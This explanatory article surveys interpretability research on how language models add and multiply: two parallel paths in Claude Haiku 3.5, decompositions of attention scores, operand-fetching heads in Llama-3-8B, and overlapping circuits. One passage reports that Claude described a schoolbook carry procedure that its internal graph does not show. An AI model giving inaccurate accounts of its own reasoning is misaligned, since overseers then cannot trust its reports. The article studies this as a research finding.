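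Carries also pass through tokens less often. If a tokenizer splits two long numbers into aligned groups of three digits, a carry passes through a pair of groups only when they add up to 999. That happens for one in 1,000 random pairs, compared with one in ten for single digits.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single question produces 1,024 attention maps. A head may also serve several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues describe one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line length. The same head attends from the second part of a long word to the first, and from 776 to 1 in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits into those two tokens. For years, it attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986. On a map of a calculation involving 1776, this pattern could easily look like a step in the arithmetic.

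Papers on small models often cite GPT-4's low multiplication scores as a reason to study the task, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and newer models do better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing any reasoning, most models get more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right, while five-digit multiplication is beyond frontier models. The study therefore used 1,000 four-digit questions, on which filler tokens improved the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Four-digit multiplication, which Bai and colleagues' two-layer network mastered with special training and reversed digits, was thus close to the limit of what large models could do without written steps, though the most recent models may have moved this limit.

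### A rough sum and an exact last digit

The strongest evidence for parallel parts comes from Anthropic's March 2025 work on how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "calc: 36+59=". The researchers started from attribution graphs rather than attention maps. *Circuit Tracing* introduces this method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute trained to approximate them. The substitute's units, called features, tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The graph's nodes are the features active on one question, and its links show how strongly each feature contributes to another.

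For 36+59, the graph contains two paths:

| Path | What the model combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | something near 36 and something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The two results together give 95, because 85 and 105, the next closest numbers ending in 5, are further from 92. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

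Neither path has a separate step that carries the 1, so this split differs from the one Quirke and Barez proposed for their small adder. But the size path must still include some information about the carry, because the tens digits alone would only place the sum between 80 and 98, leaving both 85 and 95 as candidates. It therefore needs at least approximate values for the units digits.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph shows no such procedure, so a model's plausible description of its own method can be wrong.

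The researchers tested the last-digit path on a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. The model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" is active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the correct last digit for 9 + 9 = 18.

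That covers one of the two paths. The matching test would change only the size path. For example, replacing "near 92" with "near 62" in the original sum should turn 95 into 65.

The same model also works serially within a forward pass. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9. Other features indicate that the expression has another step, and the model then uses the 9 to reach 27.

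### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs in this form could not explain attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the method treated each attention weight on a given question as a fixed number and traced only what the heads copied. This made the contributions easy to add up, but it left out any calculation the model does by changing its attention weights. The graph for 36+59 therefore shows that information about both operands reaches the "=" position, but not which heads bring it there or why they attend to those operands.

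Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by breaking down the attention score before the softmax. If the vectors at the two positions are each approximately a sum of features, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{tj} = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_n$$

Here W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, a_m is the activity of feature f_m at the reading position t, and b_n is the activity of feature f_n at position j. The formula leaves out constant terms. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to position j.

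In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "yes" to "18+5=23?" and "no" if the 5 is a 6. They found that certain heads attend from the 23 to the second operand with a weight that depends on whether the operand fits. At the 23, the model has an active feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5. In what they call concordance heads, this feature raises the attention score if the operand is 5 and lowers it if the operand is 6. In discordance heads, the effects are reversed. They found no clear evidence that the model uses the more obvious method of computing the sum and comparing it with 23.

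Suppose, for illustration, that a 5 adds 3 to a concordance head's score and a 6 subtracts 3. If the other scores stay the same, the weight on the operand relative to any other position is e⁶, or about 400, times higher for a 5 than for a 6. The comparison therefore happens when the attention weights are computed, not in a later MLP. As with the head that picks out foreign cities, a low weight doesn't mean that the token had no effect on the computation.

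The evidence for this account of the sum comes from the attention patterns and the breakdown of the scores. Kamath and colleagues ran their interventions on a different question, whether a banana is yellow, where the same heads play similar roles. Replacing a feature for yellow with one for red shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

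The method still explains each score separately, even though the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others. It also explains a head's behaviour only on the question under study. In a 2026 sequel, Luger and colleagues examined heads on a much broader range of text and found that what a head does in general rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Luger and colleagues also found a bright cell that the tokens alone could not explain. In a text about Zambia, a head attended from the first part of "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", where an earlier head had written features related to Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network seems to use positions in a similar way.

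*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes another method, which splits the query-key space into a few interpretable components, such as semantic categories.

### Heads that fetch the operands

Other researchers have traced how operands reach the position where the model produces its answer. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues found in 2023 that attention transmits the relevant information to the last token, where the MLPs generate the result. In 2025, Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues identified a sparse set of connections in Llama-3-8B that is sufficient for sums of the form A + B + C but fails on word problems and code.

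Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built on that circuit. They selected ten components and tested them on 99 sums that the model gets right. Five of the components are heads that bring operands to the last position:

| Head | Operand | Average weight on it | Accuracy without this head |
|---|---|---|---|
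| Layer 16, head 21 | A | 0.979 | 19.2% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | B | 0.878 | 37.4% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | C | 0.843 | 74.7% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | C | 0.505 | 98.0% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | C | 0.516 | no drop |

The attention weights correctly show which operand each head delivers, but they are a poor guide to how much the model's accuracy depends on that head. Heads 13 and 3 in layer 15 have similar weights, yet removing head 13 does far more damage because C has backup routes. With head 3 already removed, removing head 31 lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 41.4 per cent, and then removing head 1 in layer 16 lowered it to 12.1 per cent.

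Patching gave a similar result. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of the head for A with its output from a sum with a different A, and the model gave the answer for the new A in 98 per cent of cases. The same test succeeded in 47.5 per cent of cases on the main head for B and in only 2 per cent on the main head for C, probably because the backups still delivered the original C.

The main heads for B and C are both in layer 15, so they work in parallel, but the model could still add A and B before adding C. The MLP in layer 20 seemed a possible place for that step, because removing it lowered accuracy to 73.7 per cent. But when Khan and colleagues applied the model's final output matrix to what this MLP writes, they found almost no sign of A + B or any other pair sum. The model might still store a pair sum in a form that this matrix doesn't reveal.

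Evidence of this kind can mislead. Khan and colleagues applied the output matrix to what two later heads write, and the correct answer was among the top three tokens in 39.4 per cent of cases for a head in layer 26 and 45.5 per cent for one in layer 28. But removing either head left accuracy at 100 per cent.

Their attention maps don't help either. The head in layer 26 gives a weight of 0.587 to the start token, an attention sink, and only 0.027 to all three operands together. For the head in layer 28, the figures are 0.445 and 0.102, and signs such as "=" get more weight than the operands. The start token can't contain the answer, so a likely source is the "=" position, where the answer is already forming by these layers. If so, the heads only repeat a result that is already there, which would explain why the model doesn't need them.

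Khan and colleagues also had AI agents explain the ten components. Human raters judged eight of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent's explanations correct and the other two partly correct. They judged seven of the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent's explanations wrong, often because the agent had mistaken a signal that merely correlated with the answer for a cause.

### When the operands arrive but the answer is wrong

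Baeumel and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, on sums such as 143 + 81. GPT-NeoX correctly answered 97 per cent of additions with numbers up to 99, and GPT-2 XL only 8 per cent. The operands reached the last position in both models, so GPT-2 XL gathered them but usually failed to add them. In GPT-NeoX, the operands were readable after attention blocks but not after MLPs, whereas in GPT-2 XL they were readable after both. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL lacks a division of labour between the two kinds of block.

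Baeumel and colleagues also suggest, more doubtfully, that GPT-NeoX handles one operand explicitly and gradually transforms the other into the result, much as a function acts on its argument. They applied the model's output matrix after every attention block and checked whether an operand was the top token. For larger numbers, the first operand was the top token at some layer in 49 per cent of sums, and the second in 45 per cent. Usually only one of the two reached the top in a given sum.

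But the output matrix can only reveal an operand if the model stores it in roughly the same form as a token it is about to predict. The patching results also suggest that the operands arrive before they become readable. Replacing the attention output at the last position had its main effects in layers 12 to 19, while the operands ranked first at around layer 21 on average. The second operand may have been present earlier in another form.

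### Many rules of thumb at once

Once the operands have arrived, the MLPs combine them, and researchers have described this step in different ways. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as the result lying in a certain range or leaving a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry.

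These accounts may be compatible with each other and with Anthropic's two paths. A feature for "near 92" is a range heuristic, and a feature for "ends in 5" is a remainder heuristic. A helix has one coordinate that grows with the number and others that repeat, so neurons that read from it could detect both ranges and remainders. In each case, neurons at a single position would do the parallel work, so an attention map would not show it.

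*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines whether a model uses the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. In Llama-3-8B, the search covered layers 16 and up, because a probe could reliably read the answer at the last position from around layer 16. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16. The three formats shared a small set of neurons and overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

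For calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the wrong additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activity comes from the layers in which the answer forms, so it may already contain the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that all three formats share the last stage, but weaker evidence that they share the calculation before it.

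### One circuit or several

A model may also use different mechanisms for different sums, and the usual search for a circuit can hide this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. These are the faithfulness scores, with 1 matching the whole model:

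| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, although the circuit for each task alone cannot do the other task. The mixed circuit consists mostly of connections from those two circuits, so a high score does not prove that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

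Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for different versions of the addition task. In three of five pairs, each version's circuit also worked for the other version, while in the other two pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for both versions. This suggests that some mechanisms for addition overlap only partly, and that a circuit found with one version of a question may be incomplete for another.

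Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 whether it was written in digits or in words, but a different circuit when they only had to spell the expression out. Both tasks require the model to read the same symbols, so knowing what a model reads is not enough to tell which circuit it uses.

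Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuits for arithmetic were largely separate from those for grammar and word meaning. This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that ablating another task's circuit can hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The findings may differ because Li and Subramani compared whole heads and MLP blocks, while Kisako and colleagues compared the connections between them. Two circuits can share many components and still use different connections.

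### What carries over from the small networks

The conclusion that carries over best is that attention heads fetch the operands and MLPs do most of the calculating. The heads that check 18+5=23 are an exception, because their attention weights depend on whether the numbers fit. Redundancy also carries over, since a language model can have several heads that fetch the same operand.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one finding the size of the sum and the other its last digit. It doesn't work through the columns, so the digit-by-digit account of addition does not apply. The idea that each head has one subtask does not carry over either, because there are heads that deal with years, words and line breaks.

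It is unclear how far the two-path method extends to larger numbers. In 436 + 259 = 695, an exact last digit would be enough to fix the answer only if the estimate were off by less than 5, which is under 1 per cent of the sum. If the model worked out the last two digits exactly, the estimate could be off by almost 50. An attribution graph could show whether a model estimates larger sums more precisely, works out more digits exactly, or uses another method.

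Long answers also remain an open question. Most of these experiments used problems whose answers fit in a single token, and Kisako and colleagues evaluated only the first token of each answer. These experiments therefore don't test how a language model carries between tokens, or how it multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing out steps. Filler tokens help with that multiplication, so a natural next step would be to repeat Brauer and colleagues' swap of filler contents on it.
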